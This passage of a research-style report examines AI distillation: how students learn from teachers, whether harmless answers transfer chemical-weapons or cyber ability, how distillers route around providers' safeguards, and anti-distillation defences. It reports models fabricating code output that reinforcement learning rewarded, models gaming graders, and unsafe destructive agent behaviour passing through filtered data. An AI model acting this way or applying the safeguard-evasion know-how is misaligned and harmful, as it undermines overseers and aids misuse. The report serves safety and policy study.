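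DeepSeek owned both teacher and student, so it could generate as much data as it liked. Muennighoff and colleagues worked more like an outside customer. They collected 59,029 questions and sent them to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model through its API, which at the time returned the model's reasoning trace. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then sampled 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

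The model's AIME score rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. It reached 17 when the researchers made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Gemini solved 18. Training on all 59,000 examples gave a score of 16 and used more than 50 times the computing power. A random set of 1,000 examples gave only 11, and a set chosen only for variety gave 8, the same as no training. With so few problems, differences of one or two mean little, but the gap between good and bad selections is larger.

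A grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 answers correct, so the student is unlikely to have been memorising solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the base model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training and that the examples merely brought out what it had learned. If so, a thousand examples should help a weaker model much less. Javaheri and colleagues found some evidence of this when they generated training data from the same 1,000 questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 82.3 to 88.7 per cent on grade-school mathematics, while one with 0.5 billion went from 35.6 to 35.0. The smaller model also had a weaker teacher, so its size may not be the whole explanation.

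### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A builder with enough computing power could skip the teacher and train by reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning in September 2026, giving each model the same questions for both. The smallest student had a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, and the others had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The scores are average percentages on three mathematics tests.

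| Student's base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not run |
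| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not run |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every model except Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and combining the two beat either alone wherever Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to run it. Qwen2.5-Math 7B often wrote Python code and then made up the code's output. This often led to the right answer, so reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code.

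The last two columns show how much the teacher added for a builder who would have used reinforcement learning anyway. It added 6 to 7 points for Gemma and Llama, and 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen models. The Qwen gain may not be real, because the paper gives two different averages, 64.6 and 62.0, for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), however, found that Qwen2.5-32B improved more from fine-tuning on just 920 of R1's answers to old AIME problems than from reinforcement learning. R1 is a far stronger teacher than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, which could explain the disagreement. Javaheri and colleagues also tried two teachers that write longer reasoning, and their 7-billion-parameter student got worse, scoring 76.1 and 54.4 instead of 80.1. But they cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens when testing,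 and a student that has learned to reason at length may not have finished by then.

The cut-off may also affect the comparison of larger models, which other groups had trained on different data. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning scored 91.6 on MATH500, and the R1 student scored 90.2, though DeepSeek reports 94.3 for that student. A second reinforcement-learning model of the same size averaged 85.1 across the three tests, well below the R1 student's 91.4, possibly because its training questions were too easy. At this size, whether distillation or reinforcement learning does better seems to depend on how well each team trained its model and on the test conditions.

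### Why the combination does better

Javaheri and colleagues explain the pattern with a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model answers a question correctly at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows which problems a model can solve at all, however unreliably.

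Suppose a test has 60 easier problems and 40 hard ones. One copy of a model, trained with reinforcement learning, solves each easier problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves a hard one. Another copy, trained by distillation, solves each easier problem 70 per cent of the time and each hard one 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | Accuracy (pass@1) | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 60% |
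| After distillation | 46% | 95% |

The distilled copy scores lower on an ordinary test, but it occasionally solves problems of every kind, and reinforcement learning can make those successes more frequent. If further training brings it to 90 per cent on the easier problems and 50 per cent on the hard ones, its overall accuracy becomes 74 per cent. The first copy never solves the hard problems, so further training would have no successes on them to reward. The experiments showed the same pattern, with reinforcement learning raising accuracy more and distillation raising pass@k more at high k.

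Distillation penalises the student for giving low probability to the teacher's words, so the student has to cover all the teacher's approaches, including some it can't yet carry out, and this causes mistakes. Reinforcement learning doesn't penalise a model for dropping an approach, so the model can end up using only the few that already work. Javaheri and colleagues call this account of the pass@k results speculative.

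All of these experiments use mathematics problems, and none of the students that received both kinds of training had more than 3 billion parameters. The teachers were small too. Javaheri and colleagues argue that larger models should behave similarly, because the published recipes for several larger models also put distillation before reinforcement learning. Those recipes show that developers expect the combination to help, but they don't show how much of the final score comes from the teacher.

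### Long tasks with tools

Much of the commercial value of recent models lies in agent work, such as fixing a program over dozens of steps, and a student that can answer exam questions may still be poor at it. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained Qwen models on this kind of task using only what a paying customer can see of a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The training data left the student's reasoning section blank and gave, for each step, the API's short summary of the teacher's reasoning followed by the teacher's action. At test time the student reasoned in its own way and then acted much as the teacher would.

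One test was AppWorld, in which an agent operates everyday applications on a user's behalf. The researchers ran each teacher three times on 90 training tasks and tested the students on 168 different tasks. Luna's training runs came to only 4,218 steps. The researchers repeated the experiment with an open-weight teacher, Qwen3.6-27B.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | Student after | Performance gap recovered |
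|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 7.3 | 34.5 | 51% |
| Qwen3 4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.3 | 7.3 | 48.2 | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 11.5 | 29.8 | 37% |
| Qwen3 32B | GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.3 | 11.5 | 59.1 | 61% |

Whether students close a smaller share of the gap to a stronger teacher affects how easily they could reach a danger threshold. They did not in this experiment, where one teacher scored almost 30 points higher than the other. The smaller student closed the same share with either teacher, and the larger student closed more with the stronger one. However, the larger student's scores varied a lot between runs, and OpenAI's summaries may simply have been better than the ones the Qwen teacher wrote.

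On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs in software projects, the students got less far. The smaller one rose from 2.7 to 27.8 per cent and the larger from 5.8 to 35.2 per cent, while Luna scored 88.2 per cent. The researchers used far more data here, 2,970 successful attempts by Luna, though they trained each student only once.

Other groups have done better on this benchmark with open-weight teachers. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes more than 200,000 recorded attempts by MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B in nine programming languages. The best student score was 61.7 per cent, and the best on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, was 36.8 per cent. The paper warns that its students probably inherit their teachers' errors.

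*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) explains why this happens over long tasks. A student trained on a complete attempt imitates every step, including unfounded guesses and pointless repetition, even if the attempt succeeds. Builders usually throw away failed attempts, as Kopiczko and colleagues did with about a quarter of Luna's, so the training data has no examples of tasks the teacher can't do. Reinforcement learning is one way to get past this limit. *SWE-Master* (2026) applies it to a coding agent after fine-tuning the agent on about 60,000 examples.

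### What limits a student

The base model matters most in nearly all of these experiments. *AI-assisted annotations*, an unofficial set of notes on DeepSeek's work, lists AIME 2024 scores for R1's six students, and its figure for the 32-billion-parameter one matches the score in *s1*. The Qwen students scored 28.9 at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 at 7 billion, 69.7 at 14 billion and 72.6 at 32 billion. Size isn't the only factor, since a Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored only 70.0. The gap between base models was wider in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, where 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models scored 71.6 and 19.8 after learning from the same teacher. A company that has already built a strong base model will therefore usually end up with a more capable student than an amateur who buys the same answers, although the amateur can download a good open-weight model.

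A student may also struggle to learn from a much more capable teacher. As evidence, Javaheri and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on how distillation scales with model size, by Busbridge and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. In Javaheri and colleagues' own tests, a teacher of the student's size was only marginally better than a larger one, by 0.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent results with Luna point the other way, so a developer can't safely assume that a wide capability gap protects it.

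Whether a builder can go beyond imitation depends on computing power. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples in *s1* took about seven hours of a single processor's time. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that had no teacher, by reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this took 10,400 training steps with 512 attempted answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, so a laboratory with a strong base model and enough processors can make large gains without buying reasoning examples.

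The supply of prompts limits distillation, as does the number of requests. Libon and colleagues point out that a distiller with more requests than prompts can ask the same question repeatedly. Javaheri and colleagues tried this with their smallest student, and sampling three or eight answers per question slightly lowered its score. New prompts are easy to find in programming, where *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) combines public collections into more than 180,000 tasks from over 3,500 software projects. In a field without such collections, the distiller has to write the tasks or get the teacher to write them.

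How much a student model gains from a teacher also depends on the subject. DeepSeek could reward R1-Zero automatically in mathematics and programming, but the resulting model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek also avoided using another model to score reasoning, since models in training tend to find ways to score well without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning is harder in subjects without a reliable check, so purchased answers may account for more of a student's ability there than in mathematics. No experiment described here tests this for general capabilities, and separate evidence is needed on whether harmless answers can teach a hazardous skill.

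### The comparison nobody has published

None of these experiments shows how much a leading Chinese model owes to American ones. To find out, a laboratory would have to train its flagship several times from the same base model, with the same amount of reinforcement learning, changing only the source of the fine-tuning data. One version would use the purchased answers. Another would use answers from the laboratory's own earlier models, and a third would use answers from a freely available open-weight model. The purchased answers' contribution is then

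contribution = score with purchased answers − best score without them

Comparing against the best alternative accounts for how a laboratory would have planned differently without purchased answers. For the same reason, a fair test would spend the money saved on extra reinforcement learning for the versions trained without those answers. The laboratory would also have to remove the teacher's other uses, such as grading and writing tasks. Even then, no version would be entirely free of American models' answers, since some reach base models through the web.

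The last two columns of Javaheri and colleagues' mathematics results are a small version of this test. The difference ranged from half a point to nearly seven points depending on the base model, which is too wide a range to settle the argument about Kimi or DeepSeek in either direction.

The laboratories that could run the full test have little reason to publish it. A large contribution would support the accusations against them, and even a small one would confirm that they had trained on answers in breach of their supplier's terms. Several training runs of a flagship model would also cost a great deal for no commercial gain. Their accusers can count the requests but don't have the rival's base model, training data or reinforcement-learning system, and academics lack the computing power. A developer that trains openly on open-weight teachers could run the comparison without embarrassment,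 but the result would apply to its own base model and might be quite different for Moonshot's.

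## Whether dangerous ability crosses when the answers are harmless

A safety argument that relies on safeguards must also assume that nobody can build a dangerous system from the answers the safeguards allow. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this assumption directly for chemical weapons in a paper accepted at ICLR 2026. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which made the main teacher model.

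### The chemistry experiment

The researchers compared open-weight models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024, on eight tasks about making or handling chemical weapons. Claude's safeguards had been defeated and the open-weight models were versions that no longer refuse requests, so differences in score reflect how good the answers were, not how willing each model was to give them. The researchers then trained the open-weight models on Claude's answers to harmless chemistry questions and tested them again.

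They reported the result as the performance gap recovered, (F − W) / (S − W), where W and F are the weak model's scores before and after training and S is the strong model's score. If training raises the weak model's score from 20 to 36 and the strong model scores 60, the weak model has recovered 40 per cent of the gap. The published figures are averages over the eight tasks. All the figures below are for Llama 3.3 70B, the weak model that gained most, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model.

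| Training data | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the comparison with harmful ones | 33.7% |
| Textbooks, or the weak model's own answers | small or negative |

The comparison between harmful and harmless answers shows that a perfect filter would have cut the student's gain by about a third. The filter's true effect may be larger, because the researchers removed from the harmful data every example that mentioned a chemical used in the eight tests. A distiller facing no filter would have no reason to do that.

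The 71 per cent figure for Claude 4 Opus is the share of the gap to the old model that its student closed, not the gap to Claude 4 Opus. Suppose that in the invented example the newer teacher would score 100 and its student reaches 48. The student has recovered 70 per cent of the gap to the old model but only 35 per cent of the gap to its own teacher. For a safety argument, the student's score matters more than either percentage, because a danger threshold does not change when a better teacher is released. In both the Anthropic and OpenAI families, each later model the researchers tried as a teacher produced a better student.

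Results also varied widely between tasks. On one of the eight, the student clearly beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovering about 180 per cent of the gap. If the 71.1 per cent average includes that task, as it appears to, the other seven average about 56 per cent.

Stricter filtering did not solve the problem. The researchers also collected answers from a demonstration system that Anthropic had protected with classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts. The system blocked nearly all the questions in their main set and refused even basic chemistry questions. But the student learned about as much from the answers it allowed as from those of a similar model without the classifiers, recovering 49.0 per cent of the gap with the former and 47.2 per cent with the latter.

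### How much weight the figures can bear

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers on the main steps of the task. To check the grader, specialists in chemical weapons judged 120 pairs of answers from four of the eight tasks, and its choices matched theirs 88 per cent of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the specialists 72 per cent of the time, so the 88 per cent figure is weaker evidence of the grader's accuracy than it appears. For this reason, the researchers controlled the length of answers in all but one of their experiments.

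The grader also missed about half of the realistic mistakes that the researchers planted in good answers. One wrong step can ruin a whole chemical procedure, so a student's score could rise substantially while its instructions still failed. An older method, which counts technical keywords, caught only about a tenth of the planted mistakes. The same student recovered 61.5 per cent of the gap by that method and 38.8 per cent by the grader, so such percentages depend heavily on how answers are graded.

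Closing part of the gap to a strong model also doesn't necessarily make a student model dangerous. The researchers tested their grader on ordinary chemistry tasks, for which expert-checked published procedures were available. On a scale from 0 to 8, the published procedures scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.8. A student that closed 39 per cent of the gap between those two models would score about 1.5, a third of the published procedures' score. These tasks differ from the eight on weapons, but the scores suggest that the strong model fell some way short of expert work. The study included no laboratory test, so it can't show whether anyone could have used a student's instructions successfully.

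Another limitation is that all the students date from 2024, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this open-weight model answered 91.4 per cent of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, compared with 90.9 per cent for the closed-weight Claude Opus 4.8. On exam questions, there is hardly any gap left. If the same is true of hazardous tasks, harmless answers would add little to what an open-weight model can already do, and the danger would lie mainly in the open-weight model itself. But practical detail may be much scarcer than exam knowledge, in which case a better student with a better teacher could become far more capable at hazardous tasks than any student in the experiment.

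To estimate its marginal risk, a closed provider would also need to know what a student could learn from a strong open-weight teacher. The main comparisons were with school and undergraduate textbooks and with the weak model's own answers, which are fairly easy to beat. No independent group appears to have published a replication with either the original models or newer ones.

Even with these caveats, the experiment is evidence against the premise that permitted answers cannot raise a student's dangerous abilities, because the textbook and self-training comparisons make it hard to explain the gain by further training alone. It is still unknown how large the gain would be for a 2026 student, or whether it would take any student past a real danger threshold.

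### Whether the answers have to be close to the dangerous subject

The gain fell quickly as the training subject moved away from the target. Training on the closest harmless subject recovered about 34 per cent of the gap, and training on the next closest about 29 per cent, while more distant subjects recovered between 7 and 17 per cent. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues had found students merely copying a confident style. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that their own students did more than that, because the answers on distant subjects had a similar length and layout but produced smaller gains. They call the result somewhat promising for defenders. If only a narrow range of subjects transfers, a provider could restrict access to those subjects, for instance to customers whose identity it has checked, and sell the rest as before.

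Anthropic was more pessimistic in its September 2026 report. Citing its own research, it said that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous capabilities in biology and cyber, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student acquiring general reasoning, which improves its performance on nearly every task. If that is right, restricting a few subjects would not be enough, because exchanges about ordinary programming and planning would also transfer the ability.

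Anthropic published no figures with this claim. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's 186-page report on the security blog rud.is, gives a little more detail. Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its live service, then measured how much its defences reduced the models' gains. The defences clearly reduced the gains on programming and cyber tests, which implies that the models had gained ability without them. The results for biology were mixed.

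The two positions may be closer than they look. Cyberattack is closely related to programming, since finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. Distillers collect more programming answers than any other kind, so a student model could gain cyber skills from them even if transfer is as narrow as the chemistry experiment suggests. Biology is further from programming, and Anthropic's results there were mixed.

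The size of the campaigns matters as well. The main training set in the chemistry experiment contained 9.7 million tokens, while even the low estimate for Alibaba's 2026 collection is 300 billion. If one in 10,000 of those tokens came from a subject closely related to a dangerous one, the campaign would contain 30 million such tokens, about three times as many as the experiment used. A very large collection with "little about those subjects" may therefore still contain enough to teach from. A published test that kept the number of on-topic examples fixed while adding general ones would distinguish between the two explanations, and Anthropic seems well placed to run it.

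### An attempt to extract cyber skills

The same Anthropic report describes a case in which safeguards apparently did hinder a distiller. Before Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3, its researchers used public records of software flaws to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. They wanted to train on strong models' solutions. Anthropic, which tracks Zhipu's activity as GTG-16006, says they began with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards in this area are stricter than those of earlier Claude models. The safeguards made the attempt less effective, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable.

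Zhipu then turned to the leading model of another American laboratory, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these models specifically because they judged their safeguards weaker.

If the account is accurate, it suggests that filters covering a whole subject can work. Zhipu was asking for offensive work, though in the form of exercises, and the filter made the answers less useful. The account is weaker evidence about harmless answers, which Zhipu could still buy. It is also one company's description of how well its own product worked, and it gives no figures for how many requests the safeguards stopped or how much worse the answers became.

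The safeguards also didn't keep the skill from Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of browser attacks. Zhipu may have developed the skill from the other laboratory's answers, ordinary programming data, or its own reinforcement learning, and the public evidence doesn't show which. The case does show that a distiller blocked by one provider's filter can turn to another provider, so a safety argument that relies on such a filter has to consider what other providers sell.

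Kimi K3 is a possible second test, because the American agencies say Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude Fable 5. The British and American institutes tested it jointly for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never produced an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. On AISI's simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Even so, it did better than GLM-5.2, and it completed the full network attack in one of ten attempts.

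The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall, though neither institute drew that conclusion. Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at the hardest attacks. That pattern could plausibly come from training on a model that withholds offensive cyber work, or from a developer that did little cyber training. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what Kimi K3 learned from, so the result is consistent with the idea that safeguards limit transfer but isn't much evidence for it.

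### Whether refusals cross as well

Dangerous ability would matter less if the teacher's caution transferred with it. Anthropic said in February that this was unlikely and in September that the safeguards don't transfer, but it gave no measurements either time. The chemistry experiment can't show whether caution transfers, because its students had lost their refusals before training began.

Evaluations of Chinese open-weight models show how the models behave, regardless of what they were trained on. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the request used a published jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. It complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often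 than other Chinese models.

The non-profit SaferAI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused none of the group's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. UK AISI and CAISI also report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results suggest that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have learned to refuse requests that sound criminal but will help with much the same work when it is phrased neutrally.

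This is not a clean test of inheritance. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any classifiers their providers run alongside the model, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. Some of the difference may therefore come from filters that a student model could not copy. GLM-5.2's refusals may also come from Z.ai's own safety training rather than from Claude. To measure inheritance, someone would have to test a base model's refusals, train it on a cautious teacher's ordinary answers, and test it again.

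A student might also pick up its teacher's habits without seeing any examples of them. Cloud and colleagues (2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog) trained a teacher model to prefer owls, and a student trained on number sequences the teacher wrote came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could pass through harmless-looking data in the same way. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) extends this to agents and reports that a teacher's tendency to take destructive actions reached students through filtered data. The unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, it rose by 20 points more than in a control trained on data in the same format, although the results varied a lot between training runs. The students mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions.

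If distillation can pass on bad habits through data that shows no sign of them, it might pass on good ones too. But Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Claude and the Chinese models allegedly trained on its outputs presumably did not, so those models are unlikely to pick up Claude's caution this way. Hidden transfer is a more realistic concern for companies that distil their own models, or that build on an open-weight model and then use a related model as the teacher.

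Even if the student learned some of the teacher's refusals, users could remove them once the student's weights were public, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

Copying could also weaken the original model's protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open-weight models to look for flaws in similar closed models, because flaws are harder to find through an API when the provider monitors use. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers trained an imitation of a closed system, developed their attacks on it, and then used them on the original. A student model that closely resembled Claude would be a convenient imitation. It would help mainly against the refusals trained into Claude. The classifiers that check Claude's traffic are separate systems, and a student trained on Claude's answers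 learns much less about them.

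## Changing or withholding what each answer contains

If harmless answers can teach a student model a dangerous skill, refusing harmful requests is not enough to prevent it. A provider that wants to keep selling answers can try to make each one less useful for training by withholding part of it or changing how it reads. These response-level defences also alter the answers for customers who never train a model, so a defence is worth using only if it hinders the student model's training much more than it reduces the answers' usefulness to those customers.

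Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured both effects for nine simple defences. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the closed teacher and answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang applied each defence to the answers, trained a fresh copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each resulting set, and tested the copies on competition mathematics, Python programming and conversation. Jiang then applied each defence to the teacher's own test answers to see what customers would lose. The last column gives the share of the teacher's mathematics score that each defence removed.

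| Defence | Student: mathematics (%) | Student: programming (%) | Student: conversation (out of 10) | Customers' loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | none |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | about 0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 8% |
| 5% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 4% |
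| 15% deliberately wrong | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 13% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 24% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 84% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 4% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Under the other defences, the student's mathematics scores were within about four points of the undefended student's, a gap that could be chance on a 500-question test. Giving customers a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time reduced the teacher's accuracy for them by almost a quarter and barely affected the student. Paraphrasing broke some of the teacher's programs, lowering its programming score by 9 to 12 per cent, and gave no protection.

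Jiang measures protection by dividing the defended student's score by the undefended student's, which ignores how good the student was before training. Suppose a student starts at 60 and undefended distillation raises it to 68. A defence that removed the whole gain would still give a ratio of 0.88, which looks like weak protection. Jiang's student was already a capable assistant, so some of these defences may have removed more of the gain than the ratios suggest. On the other hand, the distiller in this test took the simplest possible approach, asking each question once and training on whatever came back.

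### Hidden reasoning, token probabilities and prefill

Removing the reasoning lowered the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. Deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change its final answer, so the procedure probably lost or garbled many answers too, and the student then trained on them. A commercial model that hides its reasoning trace still reasons before it replies and still returns the result. Its customers therefore lose much less than the table implies, and a student may learn more.

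Most providers return a summary of the reasoning trace. Customers can follow the outline of a solution but may not be able to find the step where it went wrong. Summaries hinder distillation, and Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summarising also stops a model from revealing passwords and access keys it has memorised.

Showing summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full traces protects against distillation less than it seems to. Javaheri and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter teacher solve mathematics problems, and a second model summarised each step in words, keeping its key result but not the full derivation. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the summaries and answers at first did worse than one trained on the full traces. After both went through reinforcement learning, they performed essentially the same on the two harder tests, and both beat a model trained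 with reinforcement learning alone. On easier school problems, the student trained on summaries sometimes forgot more.

The researchers repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models they could compare against full traces, and the students again performed about equally well. The researchers reported the results to the three companies before publishing. Similarly, Kopiczko and colleagues' agents closed half or more of the gap to GPT-5.6 Luna on one test using only OpenAI's summaries and the model's actions. These results make Anthropic's claim in October that distillers now collect 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens hard to interpret, because a student may not need the missing tokens.

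Hiding a model's reasoning also does not stop other models from learning from its visible answers. In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, the main teacher model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no separate reasoning trace to hide. Its student models learned from ordinary explanations of the kind any chemistry customer would want.

Withholding token probabilities is easier to justify. A distiller can still estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, but this is slow. If a word has a 5 per cent chance of coming next, estimating that chance to within two percentage points takes about 475 requests for one position in one answer. Honest customers lose a convenient way to measure how sure the model is. Libon and colleagues left token probabilities out of their experiments because few deployed models still offer them, so their results don't show how much withholding them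 hinders a student model.

Prefill lets a customer write the opening words of the model's reply. Removing it inconveniences developers who use it to force replies into a fixed format. How much removing it helps as a defence depends on what else the provider does, because prefill's main effect in the experiments by Libon and colleagues was to weaken another defence, antidistillation sampling.

### Antidistillation sampling

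A language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing among them so that the text stays plausible but a student model trained on it learns poorly. The provider doesn't know what model the distiller is training, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It also picks tasks on which it wants students to do badly, and measures the proxy's error on them as a loss ℓ.

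For each possible next token x, the method estimates how much the proxy's loss would rise if the proxy trained on that token. Doing this directly would take a separate calculation for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They compute once the direction g in which the proxy's parameters would have to move for ℓ to rise fastest, and save a second copy of the proxy shifted slightly that way. The harm from learning token x is then approximately

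Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ_P + εg) − log p(x; θ_P)] / ε

where θ_P stands for the proxy's parameters and ε is a very small number. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token would push a student in the wrong direction. The teacher then draws its next token with probability

P(x) = exp(log p_T(x) / τ + λ Δ(x)) / Z

Here p_T is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the sampling temperature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The strength λ controls how far the provider departs from the teacher's ordinary sampling, which is unchanged when λ is zero.

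Take the earlier question about a shirt that costs £40 after a 20 per cent discount. Suppose the teacher has written "The old price was 40" and is choosing among three words before "0.8". "Divided by" and "over" both lead to £50, while "times" leads to the wrong answer, £32. With a temperature of 1 and invented values for Δ, the probabilities are:

| Next word | Δ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
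| divided by | −1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| over | +1 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| times | +2 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

A moderate setting mostly moves probability from one correct wording to another, but it almost triples the chance of a mistake. At the strong setting, the wrong word is the most likely, which harms the customer as well as the student model.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, so the effect carried over to a model family other than the proxy's. The student ended up worse than before it trained, even though the teacher still got 70 per cent of its answers right. Raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its answers more random, did the same harm only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 per cent.

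That is a real improvement on randomness, but a provider would struggle to sell a model that lost so much accuracy. The method also slows the model down. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, reproduced it with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, which wrote 14.6 tokens a second with the defence and 21.5 without it. Even at a setting they chose to be mild, about 10 per cent of answers fell into repetition and 19 per cent lacked a final answer. However, they were promoting a rival defence, and a better-tuned version of this one might do less damage.

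Measuring only accuracy can also understate what customers lose. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, argues that developers must also check whether the teacher's reasoning is fluent and usable. A customer who reads a contradictory explanation has reason to doubt even a correct answer.

Savani and colleagues point out that a provider using antidistillation sampling can choose ℓ to represent any ability it wants to protect. This matters for safety because the provider could in principle aim the defence at weapons-related chemistry, so that harmless answers would teach as little as possible about it. Savani and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show whether this would work.

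### Distillers who respond to the defence

Savani and colleagues tested a distiller that asked each question once and trained on the answers as they came. Libon and colleagues argue that no one can say whether a defence works without first describing the distiller it has to stop. They describe one by three things, written (Q, D, P):

- Q, the query budget, is the total number of requests the distiller can make.
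- D, the data budget, is the number of different prompts it has.
- P, the interface profile, covers what a customer can send, what the provider does to the answer before returning it, and what comes back.

The analysis sets no limit on what the distiller does on its own computers, such as cleaning text or discarding bad answers, because the provider can't restrict it. Q and D need separate limits because good prompts take a lot of work to write, whereas repeating a request costs only its price. A distiller with more requests than prompts can ask again when an answer is poor, but one with more prompts than requests has to choose which prompts to send.

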